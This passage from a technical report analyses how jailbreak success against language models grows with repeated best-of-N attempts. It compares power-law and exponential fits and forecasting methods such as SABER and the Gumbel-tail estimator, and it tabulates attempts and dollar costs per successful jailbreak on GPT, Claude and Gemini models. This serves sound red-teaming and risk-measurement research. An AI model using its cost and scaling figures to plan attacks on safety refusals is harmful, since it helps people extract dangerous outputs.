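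On log-log axes, the steepness of the curve at k is ν + μk, so the exponential term hardly shows at first. The table uses ν = 0.4, μ = 0.001 and C = 1:

| Replies (k) | Failure rate, power law only | Failure rate, both terms | Steepness with both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.8% | 39.4% | 0.41 |
| 100 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.0001% | 10.4 |

Halder and colleagues compare two models attacked with added text. For a strong OpenAI model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the curve stayed roughly straight, as a power law predicts. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, it bent sharply downward. They conclude that the form of the law depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

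A straight line is weaker evidence than a bent one, however, because it shows only that μk stayed small over the range tested. A strong model whose safest request had a p of one in 100,000 would produce a nearly straight line for thousands of replies and then bend in the same way.

According to the abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the main trends were stable across models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, both methods of producing the text, and two sets of requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The paper also offers an explanation based on spin glasses, which are disordered magnets with many competing stable states. In this simplified model, a reply is a string of two-valued tokens, likely replies form clusters, and some clusters count as unsafe. Added text acts like a magnetic field that pulls replies towards the unsafe clusters. Short added text corresponds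 to a weak field, which leaves some requests almost perfectly safe and produces a power law. Long added text corresponds to a strong field, which gives every request some chance of an unsafe reply and produces the exponential term. One mechanism could therefore produce both kinds of curve, but the simplified model matches real language models only qualitatively.

### A barrier for each request

Biroli builds on the barrier formula, which combines a fixed barrier for each request with a random one for each variant. The overall barrier of a request across all variants is E = −log(p), so a barrier of 3 means p is 5%, and a barrier of 7 means p is 0.09%.

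Across requests, E roughly follows a bell curve. This makes p log-normal, meaning that its logarithm has a bell-shaped distribution. The width of the bell matters as much as its centre, as the fitted values for two Qwen models show:

| Request | p on Qwen2.5 3B | p on Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Median difficulty | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| One standard deviation harder | 2.7% | 0.21% |
| Two standard deviations harder | 1.5% | 0.036% |
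| Three standard deviations harder | 0.9% | 0.006% |

As p approaches zero, a log-normal density eventually falls below any power law. It does not fall fast enough to meet the condition in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, so the failure rate takes a middle course, faster than any fixed power of N but slower than an exponential. On log-log axes the curve keeps getting steeper. For large N, its steepness is approximately

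log(N × median p) ÷ σ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of E. The exponent therefore grows with the logarithm of N and never levels off. It grows faster when requests are similar in difficulty, because there are then fewer very hard ones to slow the decline.

On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Biroli found that the exponent rose from about 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 at N between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of a plateau. This contradicts *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models*, where Feng and colleagues assume a Beta distribution and therefore a fixed exponent at large N.

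### How the hardest request takes over

Beyond that range, the curve for the same model turned exponential, as in the experiments of Halder and colleagues. Biroli attributes the turn to the size of the test set. Take a set of only three requests, with p equal to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The table gives the chance that each one survives N attempts:

| Attempts (N) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Average failure rate |
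|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 12% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.005% | about 0.002% |

Up to 1,000 attempts, the average failure rate falls gradually, because harder requests remain unbroken after easier ones are broken. Beyond that, only the hardest request matters, and its chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially. Increasing N from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the average failure rate about 8,000-fold, although the model and the attack have not changed. A fourth request with p = 0.0001 would keep the average at 9% after 10,000 attempts and delay the steep drop until about ten times as many attempts.

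Any finite test set behaves this way if every request has a p above zero. Its failure rate is an average of exponentials, which can look like a power law over a limited range. *Optimal approximations of power-laws with exponentials* (Bochud and Challet) gives a method for approximating a power law with any exponent by a weighted sum of exponentials. Having enough requests spread over a wide range of difficulty extends the resemblance to more attempts, but it ends once the hardest request accounts for most of the remaining failures.

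Biroli tested this on 400 AdvBench requests with 10,000 attempts at each. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the main judge flagged at least 90 replies to every request, so the hardest request had a p of about 0.9% and should have begun to determine the curve after roughly 110 attempts. The measured exponent followed the log-normal prediction to around that point and then rose from about 2 to about 100. In random subsets of the requests, the curve also stayed log-normal until the subset's own hardest request began to determine it, which happened later in larger subsets. The point where the curve changes therefore depends on how many requests are tested and is not a fixed property of the model.

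The judge's errors may have determined where the curve turned exponential. In a hand check, almost all the flagged replies to the 20 hardest requests were false alarms. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of refusals, every request appears to have a p of at least 1%, and the curve must turn exponential after a few hundred attempts, even if the model never complies. With a stricter judge, Biroli saw no turn within 10,000 attempts, and the fitted curve turns at about 20,000. Halder and colleagues also used an automated judge, so part of their μ could come from judging error, especially if the added text led to odd replies that were hard to classify.

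### Whether the exponent drifts before that point

The finite test set explains the final collapse, but the earlier drift needs separate evidence. The low starting value of 0.1 means little, because Biroli measures the slope of the failure rate, which is close to flat at small N for any distribution while almost every request is still unbroken. Hughes and colleagues instead fitted −log(ASR), whose slope on the same data would be about 0.4 at N = 2. Even when p follows the Beta distribution with b = 0.4 from the previous section's example, the slope of the failure rate averages 0.19 between 1 and 10 attempts and 0.35 between 10 and 100, then settles at 0.4. Both theories therefore predict an early rise, and they differ in whether it stops.

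The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gives the clearest answer, because no single request accounted for more than half of the failure rate until N = 5,000:

| Attempts (N) | Measured exponent, main judge | Measured exponent, stricter judge | Biroli's prediction, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
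| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Under both judges, the exponent rose by similar steps each time N roughly tripled and did not level off. The exact shape of this rise is less certain. Biroli's approximate formula, with constants fitted to the main judge's verdicts, gives an exponent of about 1.2 at N = 3,000, well above the measured 0.89. A few requests on which no attempt succeeded may explain some of the difference, since they keep the measured failure rate high.

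The curves of Hughes and colleagues look straight up to 10,000 attempts, which seems to conflict with this, but the bias from shuffling would also hide a steepening curve. After an approximate correction, the exponent on GPT-4o rises from about 0.33 between 100 and 1,000 attempts to 0.58 between 1,000 and 10,000. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rises from 0.29 to 0.38 over the same ranges. With 159 requests, these estimates are rough, and the rise on Claude could be chance, but both changes are in the direction Biroli predicts.

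The exponent also depends heavily on the strength of the attack. When Biroli halved the random noise applied to the 3-billion-parameter model, requests became harder on average and differed more in difficulty. At N = 100, the formula gives an exponent of about 0.17 for the weaker noise and 2.4 for the stronger. An exponent measured with one attack is therefore not a general measure of a model's resistance. Halder and colleagues also found steeper curves under stronger attacks.

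### What would decide between the two accounts

Biroli's explanation of the turn from a power law to an exponential requires only independent attempts and a finite number of requests, not the barrier model, so it could also apply to the added-text experiments. If it does, text that raises p for the hardest requests would bring the turn within the range tested. Without that text, or on a stronger model, the hardest requests would remain so hard that the turn would come after the last measurement. This would produce the pattern that Halder and colleagues reported, with no change in the underlying law.

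Biroli has shown only that this explanation is possible for their results. The experiments did not include adversarial text of this kind, and Biroli says that the barrier model does not describe attacks such as GCG, which search step by step for a better input. Alternatively, strong added text may give every request a minimum chance of success, including requests outside the test set. μ would then be a real property of the model under that attack.

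As researchers add requests to the test set, the fitted μ should level off if the minimum is real and keep shrinking if the hardest request sets it. The easiest test would be to refit μ on random subsets of the requests that Halder and colleagues have already used. People would also have to check the successes on the hardest requests, since a judge with a steady false-alarm rate would make μ level off too.

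Collecting new data would take a lot of computation. If difficulty follows the log-normal curve fitted to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the hardest of 400 requests typically starts to dominate at about 15,000 attempts, and the hardest of 4,000 at about 48,000. Following the larger set to 100,000 attempts would take 400 million replies, 100 times as many as in one of Biroli's long runs. On the 3-billion-parameter model, that point would move only from about 110 attempts to 160, a shift that would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a fixed minimum.

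The evidence for a drifting exponent is also narrower than the claim. Biroli made 10,000 attempts per request on only two models, both small, open Qwen models, and varied the inputs by adding noise to their embeddings. Biroli tested random changes to the letters, as in the original attack, on one model with 100 variants of each of 100 requests. The barrier model fitted those results well, but they stop at 100 attempts, so the exponent's behavior beyond that point is untested for this kind of change. In a check on 200 HarmBench requests, the barrier model again fitted the data, but 86 of the requests never succeeded in 1,950 attempts under the stricter judge, and 135 never did when both judges had to agree. With so many requests never succeeding, the hard end of the distribution is largely unmeasured. A much better test would be a long run with altered text on a large model, recording every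 attempt instead of stopping at the first success.

### Whether every request eventually falls

Neither account proves that enough attempts will break every request. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), which analyses repeated sampling on ordinary problems, states that success becomes certain in the long run for any problem with a fixed chance p above zero of success on each attempt, but that there may be a "hard core of unreachable problems". Both accounts assume an answer to whether any harmful request belongs to such a core.

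In Halder and colleagues' formula, a μ above zero means that every request can be broken, but they infer μ from the requests they tested. Their theorem also allows μ and ν to both be zero, in which case a fixed share of requests is never broken. Biroli's log-normal distribution gives every request a p above zero by definition, and the fitting procedure treats an unbroken request as one whose p is too small to measure. On the 7-billion-parameter model, 4 of the 400 requests remained unbroken after all 10,000 attempts under the main judge, and 43 did when both judges had to agree that an attempt had succeeded. We can't tell from the data whether p is zero for any of them.

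In theory, p is never zero when the temperature is above zero, unless the software discards unlikely tokens. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token some chance, so every possible reply has some chance too. But that chance may be too small to matter. A request with a p of one in a million would need about 690,000 attempts for an even chance of success, and one with a p of one in a trillion would need about 690 billion.

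## Predicting success at large budgets from small tests

A test with 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests produces up to 1.59 million replies, all of which a judge has to grade. Hughes and colleagues estimate that such a run on Gemini 1.5 Pro costs about $3,400, compared with $340 for 1,000 attempts per request. A developer with several models and languages to test can't afford many full runs, and some attackers can make more attempts than any tester. Testers therefore measure the success rate at a small number of attempts, n, and use it to forecast the rate at a larger number, N.

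Prediction is difficult for requests on which every attempt in the small test failed. A run of 100 failures is compatible with a per-attempt success probability p of 1% or of one in a million. The forecasting methods differ mainly in what they assume about these requests.

### Counting recorded successes

For a request with H successes in G recorded attempts, the counting formula from the start of the report estimates the chance of success within N attempts as

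1 − C(G − H, N) ÷ C(G, N).

The formula makes no assumption about how p varies between requests. Biroli applied it to records of 10,000 attempts to get measured curves for checking forecasts. The formula cannot make forecasts itself, because N can't be larger than G.

Estimating p as H/G and putting it into the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gets around this limit but gives very inaccurate forecasts for hard requests. Suppose a request has a true p of 0.1%, so that 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. About 90% of tests with 100 attempts will have no successes, which gives an estimate of zero for p and a forecast of 0%. The other 10% will have at least one success, which gives an estimate of at least 1% and a forecast of nearly 100%. The average forecast is 9.5%, far below the true 63%.

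Over a whole test set, this method's forecast of ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts is almost the same as ASR@100, because it assumes that any request that succeeded at least once in the 100 attempts is certain to succeed within 1,000 and that the rest never will.

### Extending a straight line

Hughes and colleagues predicted success rates with the power law −log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b). They fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and extended it to 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and speech. They repeated this for 100 shuffles of the records and averaged the predictions.

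The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech, or 4.6 overall. With text, success rates on the six GPT, Claude and Gemini models rose by an average of about 15 points between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, so the line predicted most of the rise.

The forecasts were accurate where the final success rate was low, as on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with images, but consistently too low where it was high. Hughes and colleagues attribute part of this error to the shuffling, which flattens the averaged curve near the last recorded attempt and so makes the fitted line too flat. If the exponent rises with N, as Biroli found on small models, a straight line would be too flat even if fitted to perfect data.

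They tried to correct the problem by giving each unbroken request a small p instead of zero. For a request that broke at attempt n, they estimated p as 1/n. For an unbroken request, they drew p at random between the lowest of those estimates and a value about 32 times smaller. They chose this range so that a short run on GPT-4o-mini would match a longer one.

With text, the correction cut the error from 5.0 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With images, the corrected forecast was 32 points too high on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 too high on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where the measured success rates were 33% and 25%. The unbroken requests on these more resistant models were evidently much harder than the range allowed. A correction tuned on an easily broken model can therefore make forecasts for a resistant one less accurate.

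### Fitting the distribution of difficulty

Uneven difficulty between requests determines the shape of the success curve, so a tester can estimate the distribution of p first and calculate the curve from it. Schaeffer and colleagues developed an estimator of this kind. It has three steps:

1. Choose a flexible family of distributions for p, such as a Beta distribution with an adjustable maximum.
2. Find the member of the family that makes the recorded numbers of successes most likely.
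3. Average 1 − (1 − p)^N over the fitted distribution to get the success rate at any N.

In the second step, the estimator fits a distribution of p across all requests rather than assigning a value to each unbroken one. If a test with 1,000 attempts leaves 30% of requests unbroken, the fitting procedure favors distributions with about 30% of their mass between zero and 1 in 1,000. The shape of the chosen distribution family then determines how those requests are spread within that range.

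Schaeffer and colleagues compared this estimator with an ordinary line fit on synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent b. They repeatedly discarded some of the problems and attempts and checked how well each method recovered b from the rest. Their estimator's relative error was about a tenth of the line fit's, which they equate to needing 100 to 10,000 times less computation. It also did well on data from a different family of distributions than the one they fitted.

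These results concern b, not the success rate. An error in b has a modest effect over a short range. If 20% of requests are unbroken and b is 0.4, ten times as many attempts should leave about 8.0% unbroken, while an estimate of b that is 10% too high would predict 7.3%. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted both methods to all the attempts in the real jailbreaking data and compared the exponents. They did not use the start of a jailbreaking run to forecast the rest, so there is no error in percentage points to compare with the line fit's 4.6.

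### SABER and the anchored formula

Feng and colleagues, who attacked GPT-4.1-mini with text, did run that test. Their method, SABER (scaling-aware best-of-N estimation of risk), assumes that p follows a Beta(α, β) distribution across requests. The probability of seeing k successes in n attempts at a randomly chosen request is then

C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) ÷ B(α, β),

where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y) ÷ Γ(x + y). This is called the beta-binomial distribution. SABER chooses the α and β that make the recorded counts for all requests most likely.

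A simpler method estimates p as k/n for each request and fits a Beta distribution to those estimates, but this treats rough estimates as exact. The beta-binomial fit treats a request with no successes only as evidence that p is small. In the earlier worked example, a request with no successes in 100 attempts still had an average p of 0.38%.

Since the failure rate under a Beta distribution falls as N^(−α) at large N, a tester who has measured ASR@n can scale the failure rate down from there:

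ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator. In the same example, where α is 0.4 and β is 4, 26.4% of requests were unbroken after 100 attempts. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies that share by 0.1^0.4, or 0.398, which leaves 10.5% unbroken. The forecast success rate is therefore 89.5%, compared with an exact figure of 89.4%. The formula uses only α and one measured point, so an error in β does not affect the forecast, and the measured point partly corrects for a distribution that is not quite Beta.

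The anchored formula resembles the line of Hughes and colleagues, but it is a power law in the failure rate, while theirs is a power law in −log(ASR). The two agree only when the success rate is close to 100%. With an exponent of 0.3 and ten times as many attempts, both laws forecast a rise from 90% to 95%. If the success rate starts at 20%, the anchored formula forecasts 60% and the other law 45%. On a resistant model, the choice of formula can therefore matter more than the precision of the fit.

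### How accurate SABER was

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. The attacks were random changes to the text; ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that weakens refusals; and Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to reword requests. For each of 159 requests, they made 10,000 attempts and drew 100 of them at random. They used these samples to forecast ASR@1,000, then compared the forecast with the result from all 10,000 attempts.

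SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a baseline. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 individual results average 1.66, as the abstract reports. The baseline puts H/G into the formula for independent attempts. Its forecast is practically the same as ASR@100, so its 12-point error is the average rise in the success rate between 100 and 1,000 attempts. SABER's 86% reduction in error is therefore an improvement on assuming no rise at all. Feng and colleagues also tried a line fit like the one from the original experiment, and the anchored formula did better in the settings they compared.

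For random text changes alone, the results were somewhat less accurate:

| Target model | Judge | Fitted α | Measured ASR@1,000 | SABER forecast | Baseline forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 0.37 | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.31 | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench classifier | 0.81 | 97.6% | 96.4% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.54 | 88.0% | 88.9% | 65.4% |

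The average error here is 2.8 points for SABER and 19.0 for the baseline. The overall average is lower partly because some of the other attacks succeeded on nearly every request within 100 attempts, which left little to forecast.

Of the 12 forecasts, nine were too low and two too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and leave its cause to future work. SABER holds the exponent fixed, so its forecasts would be too low if the exponent keeps rising with N. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high.

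Three of the 12 combinations also failed or nearly failed a statistical check of the Beta assumption. Feng and colleagues attribute this to borderline results or to an unusual number of requests with p close to 0 or 1. They describe a version of the statistical model in which a fixed share of requests can never succeed, but they do not report testing it, and that share would be very hard to estimate from a short run.

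### How to divide a small test

Increasing n from 50 to 200 reduced SABER's average error at N = 1,000 from 2.3 to 1.3 points. Testing fewer requests raised the error, from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.1 with a random 80 and 2.9 with 40.

Feng and colleagues also simulated how best to divide 10,000 attempts among requests when p follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4. The estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Beyond a moderate number of attempts, trying a new request gives more information about the distribution than repeating an old one. HarmBench has too few requests for this, so in practice a tester would use all of them and make more attempts at each.

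The simulation assumes that the Beta distribution is correct. After ten attempts at a request, a tester can barely tell whether its p is 0.1% or 0.001%, so the forecast for large N depends mainly on the assumed shape of the distribution. Checking that shape still requires long runs on at least some requests.

Feng and colleagues also calculate a margin of error for SABER's forecasts from the uncertainty in α. For the anchored formula, their calculation assumes ASR@n is exact. But if the 159 requests are a sample from a larger set, a measured ASR@100 of 73.6% has a margin of about 7 points either way, which produces a margin of almost 3 points in the forecast for N = 1,000.

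### Forecasting the number of attempts

A tester can turn the anchored formula round to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need for a target success rate τ:

N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) ÷ (1 − τ)]^(1/α).

Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to forecast how many attempts three attacks would need to reach 95% success. For random text changes on Llama 3.1 8B, they forecast 466 attempts and measured 484. For Jailbreak-R1, they forecast 382 and measured 320 on Llama 3.1 8B, and forecast 197 and measured 223 on GPT-4.1-mini. All of these numbers are close to the 200 attempts already made.

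When the target success rate is far above the measured one, the estimated number of attempts is very sensitive to α. In the worked example, where 73.6% of requests break within 100 attempts, reaching 95% takes about 6,400 attempts if α is 0.4 and 25,600 if it is 0.3. The same change in α lowers the forecast of ASR@1,000 by less than three percentage points. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, the remaining requests break more slowly when α is smaller, although they write that a small α means rapidly growing risk and a modest number of attempts.

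### From 100 attempts to 10,000

SABER's published tests end at 1,000 attempts, ten times the size of the small test. Biroli extrapolated a hundredfold, from 100 variants of each request to 10,000, on two small Qwen models. Biroli's law fits five numbers: the average and spread across requests of each of two barriers to compliance, and the correlation between the barriers. Under this law, p is roughly log-normal, so the exponent rises with N.

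Biroli fitted SABER's Beta distribution and an ordinary power law to the same range and compared all three forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 attempts. The errors are on a logarithmic scale. Converted to ratios, they show by what factor a typical forecast missed the failure rate:

| Model | Judge | Biroli's law | Beta distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Main | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
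| Qwen2.5 3B | Stricter | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Both must agree | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Main | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Stricter | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Both must agree | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Biroli's law had the smallest error in all six cases. The difference matters more when the failure rate is high. If 20% of requests are actually unbroken, a forecast that is too high by a factor of 1.7 gives 34%, but if 0.1% are unbroken, the same factor changes the success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On the 3-billion-parameter model under the main judge, Biroli's law and the Beta distribution were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. They diverged only after the failure rate had fallen below 0.1%, when both forecast almost complete success.

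The test shows that the form of Biroli's law fits better over this range, but not that the law saves effort. To fit it, Biroli collected 300 replies to each of the 100 variants, or 30,000 replies per request, while the run that the law predicted took only 10,000. The published results do not show how well the five numbers could be estimated from 100 replies per request, which is all that SABER used in its main test.

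The treatment of hard requests again affected accuracy. Biroli's main fit keeps requests that were never broken and treats each one's record of failures as an upper limit on p. An alternative version fitted each request separately and dropped those with fewer than three successes. On the 7-billion-parameter model, when both judges had to agree, this raised the typical error from a factor of 1.05 to 1.7, worse than either rival. Choosing the right family of curves therefore helps little if the tester discards the requests that determine its tail.

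To test the law on new requests, Biroli fitted it to a random half of the 400 requests and predicted the success rate on the other half. Under the stricter labels, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.2, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the Beta distribution. Under the main judge on the smaller model, they were typically off by a factor of 2.9 for Biroli's law and 3.9 for the Beta distribution. In that case, one or two very hard requests dominated the failure rate in each half, and no fit to the other half could have predicted them.

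On 200 HarmBench requests, with the methods fitted to 50 variants and tested on a separate run of 1,950 attempts, Biroli's law again did best under the main judge. Under the stricter labels, all the methods came within a factor of 1.1. Many of the requests never produced a successful attack under those labels, so the failure rate barely changed and even a poor method could predict it.

### The worst of many different queries

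ASR@N measures success over repeated attempts at a fixed list of requests. A company that serves millions of people may care more about whether any user's input will produce a dangerous reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting this.

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single reply to it shows a specified behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. It tends to rise with n, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually effective wording. Forecasts of this risk depend on the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, whereas ASR@N at large N depends on the requests with the lowest success probabilities.

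The method is easiest to follow as a calculation on the elicitation probability p of each query:

1. Convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. For each of the ten highest scores, find the logarithm of the share of test queries that score above it.
3. Fit a straight line, log(share above ψ) = cψ + d, where c is negative.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

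Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, shows that the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard forms under fairly general conditions. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that looks straight on these axes.

The straight line implies that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by a constant factor. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^(−8), and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10^(−6). The exponent shrinks in magnitude from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast is 10^(−4.5) for the top 1 in 10,000 and about 10^(−3.4), or 0.04%, for the top 1 in 100,000. A test in which every query appeared safe can therefore forecast a noticeable risk at a larger scale.

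For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Measuring very small probabilities by sampling replies would have taken a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability that the target model would produce a particular harmful statement or keyword. This takes one pass through the model, but it requires access to token probabilities and only approximates the chance of a useful harmful answer.

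Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, on two Claude models and their base models, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error in this wider set was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250.

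The forecasts missed by an average factor of 50, even though 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Some of those misses may be harmless. For example, a forecast of 10^(−12) is off by a factor of 10,000 if the true risk is 10^(−8), but either risk is negligible for 90,000 queries. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Because the line is based on only ten queries, a different random test set can change the forecast considerably.

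Jones and colleagues also define an aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful reply when every query gets one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

The chance of getting at least one harmful reply across many queries can be high even if the worst query is fairly safe, because many small probabilities add up. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

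### What invalidates a forecast

All these methods assume that the requests, the attack and the model stay the same as in the small test. Feng and colleagues stress that α and β describe one set of requests under one attack and one judge, so a change in the requests can alter every extrapolation. Biroli found that, under the main judge, the average barrier ranged from 2.6 in HarmBench's easiest subject category (a typical p of 7.4%) to 3.8 in the hardest (2.2%). The differences between categories were not statistically significant under the stricter labels. Collecting queries from a trial release can make a test set more realistic, as Jones and colleagues note, but it does not show how users' queries will change later.

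A change of attack can have a much larger effect. Biroli tested the same 100 requests on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and found a typical p of 1.4% with scrambled letters and 4.9% with noise added to the embeddings. The growth rate can also change. When Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes succeeded less often than ADV-LLM on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a forecast for either attack would have been a poor guide to the other.

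Hughes and colleagues tested random changes combined with a second kind of attack. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, random text changes alone reached a success rate of 74% after 6,000 attempts. The combined attack reached the same rate after 218 attempts and 89% after 6,000. With images on Gemini 1.5 Flash, combining the attacks raised the success rate after 6,000 attempts from 45% to 100%. These differences are far larger than the forecasting methods' reported errors of a few percentage points, so a precise forecast for a weak attack can greatly understate the risk from a stronger one.

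The assumption of independent attempts also fails when an attacker adapts. The formulas predict that after a long series of failures the next attempt will probably fail too, but this need not be true if the attacker learns from each refusal. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt.

Attackers' tools also improve after a test. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that attack success on a fixed target depends on the capability gap between attacker and target. It warns that better open models will increase the risk to systems already in use, while attackers with fixed abilities, such as humans, may become ineffective against future models. A developer would therefore have to repeat the small test when stronger attacking models appear, even if the deployed model has not changed.

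## What each further attempt gains and costs

A forecast gives the success rate after N attempts. Whether an attacker would make that many attempts depends on how much the later ones raise that rate and what they cost.

### Two measures of the gain

The gain from one more attempt at every request is ASR@(N + 1) − ASR@N. If attempts are independent, this equals the average of p × (1 − p)^N over the requests, where p is a request's chance of success on each attempt, because attempt N + 1 adds a success only where the first N failed. Each of these terms shrinks as N grows, so the gain per attempt falls on every model. These diminishing returns follow from the arithmetic and are not evidence that a model resists the attack well.

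The gain from a tenfold increase, ASR@10N − ASR@N, differs more between models, because it can rise before it falls.

Two published success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are enough to illustrate both measures, if the rate follows the power law −log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b). The rate was 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000, so −log(ASR) fell from 0.892 to 0.248, a factor of 3.59, while N grew a hundredfold. That makes b = log 3.59 ÷ log 100, or about 0.28, and a = 0.892 × 3.59, or about 3.2. The resulting curve is:

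| Attempts (N) | ASR@N | Gain over the last tenfold increase | Gain from the next attempt | Attempts per further success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 23 points | 0.10 points | 580 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 21 points | 0.008 points | 4,600 |
| 10,000 | 78% | 16 points | 0.0005 points | 41,000 |
| 100,000 | 88% | 10 points | 0.00003 points | 390,000 |

The last column counts only attempts at requests that have not yet succeeded, since the attacker has no reason to continue with the others. On this curve, reaching a 95% success rate takes about three million attempts per request.

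This calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Its value at 1,000 attempts agrees with the 62.7% that Hughes and colleagues measured, but they made no attempts beyond 10,000. The long extrapolation is also sensitive to the success rate at N = 100, which was inflated because the records were shuffled. An approximate correction lowers that rate from 41% to 31%. The same calculation then gives b = 0.34 and reaches 95% after about 1.1 million attempts. If the exponent rises with N, as Biroli argues, even fewer attempts would be needed.

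Under this power law, the gain from a tenfold increase in attempts is largest around the point where the success rate passes 37%, which is where −log(ASR) equals 1. Gains can therefore keep growing while a model is below that point. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts added 18 percentage points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 added 20. A tester who stopped at 1,000 would have seen no sign that the gain per tenfold increase was shrinking.

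### How early the successes come

The shares of successes achieved within the first 100 attempts also come from shuffled records. They were 53% to 71% on the Claude and GPT models and 22% to 30% on the Gemini models. The same approximate correction lowers them to between 40% and 60% for Claude and GPT and between 10% and 13% for Gemini.

Adaptive attacks on newer models also succeed early. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that more than half of the apparent successes of the adaptive attack TAP on Claude Fable 5.1 came at the first step (364 of 670). The same was true of more than half on Fable 5. But each step tries several rewordings, and the attack stopped after three steps, so these results do not show what hundreds of further attempts would add.

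The same study disguised the text of each of 7,826 requests in six fixed ways, such as encoding it. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). Current models therefore refuse nearly all requests disguised in a familiar way, though six attempts per request are too few to show much about success rates at large N.

### What the attempts cost in 2024

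Hughes and colleagues estimate that 100 attempts at each of the 159 requests cost about $9 on GPT-4o, including the judge. For GPT-4o-mini, less than $2 was enough to pass a 50% success rate. Dividing the published costs by the number of requests broken at each stage shows how quickly the price of a further success rises:

| Model | Gain, 100 to 1,000 attempts | Gain, 1,000 to 10,000 | Cost per success, first 100 | Cost per further success, 100 to 1,000 | Cost per further success, 1,000 to 10,000 |
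|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21 points | 10 points | $0.03 | $0.87 | $19 |
| GPT-4o | 25 points | 14 points | $0.11 | $1.96 | $34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 points | 15 points | $0.21 | $3.56 | $50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 19 points | 8 points | $0.13 | $3.91 | $97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23 points | 22 points | $0.74 | $5.28 | $56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18 points | 20 points | $1.94 | $10.53 | $96 |

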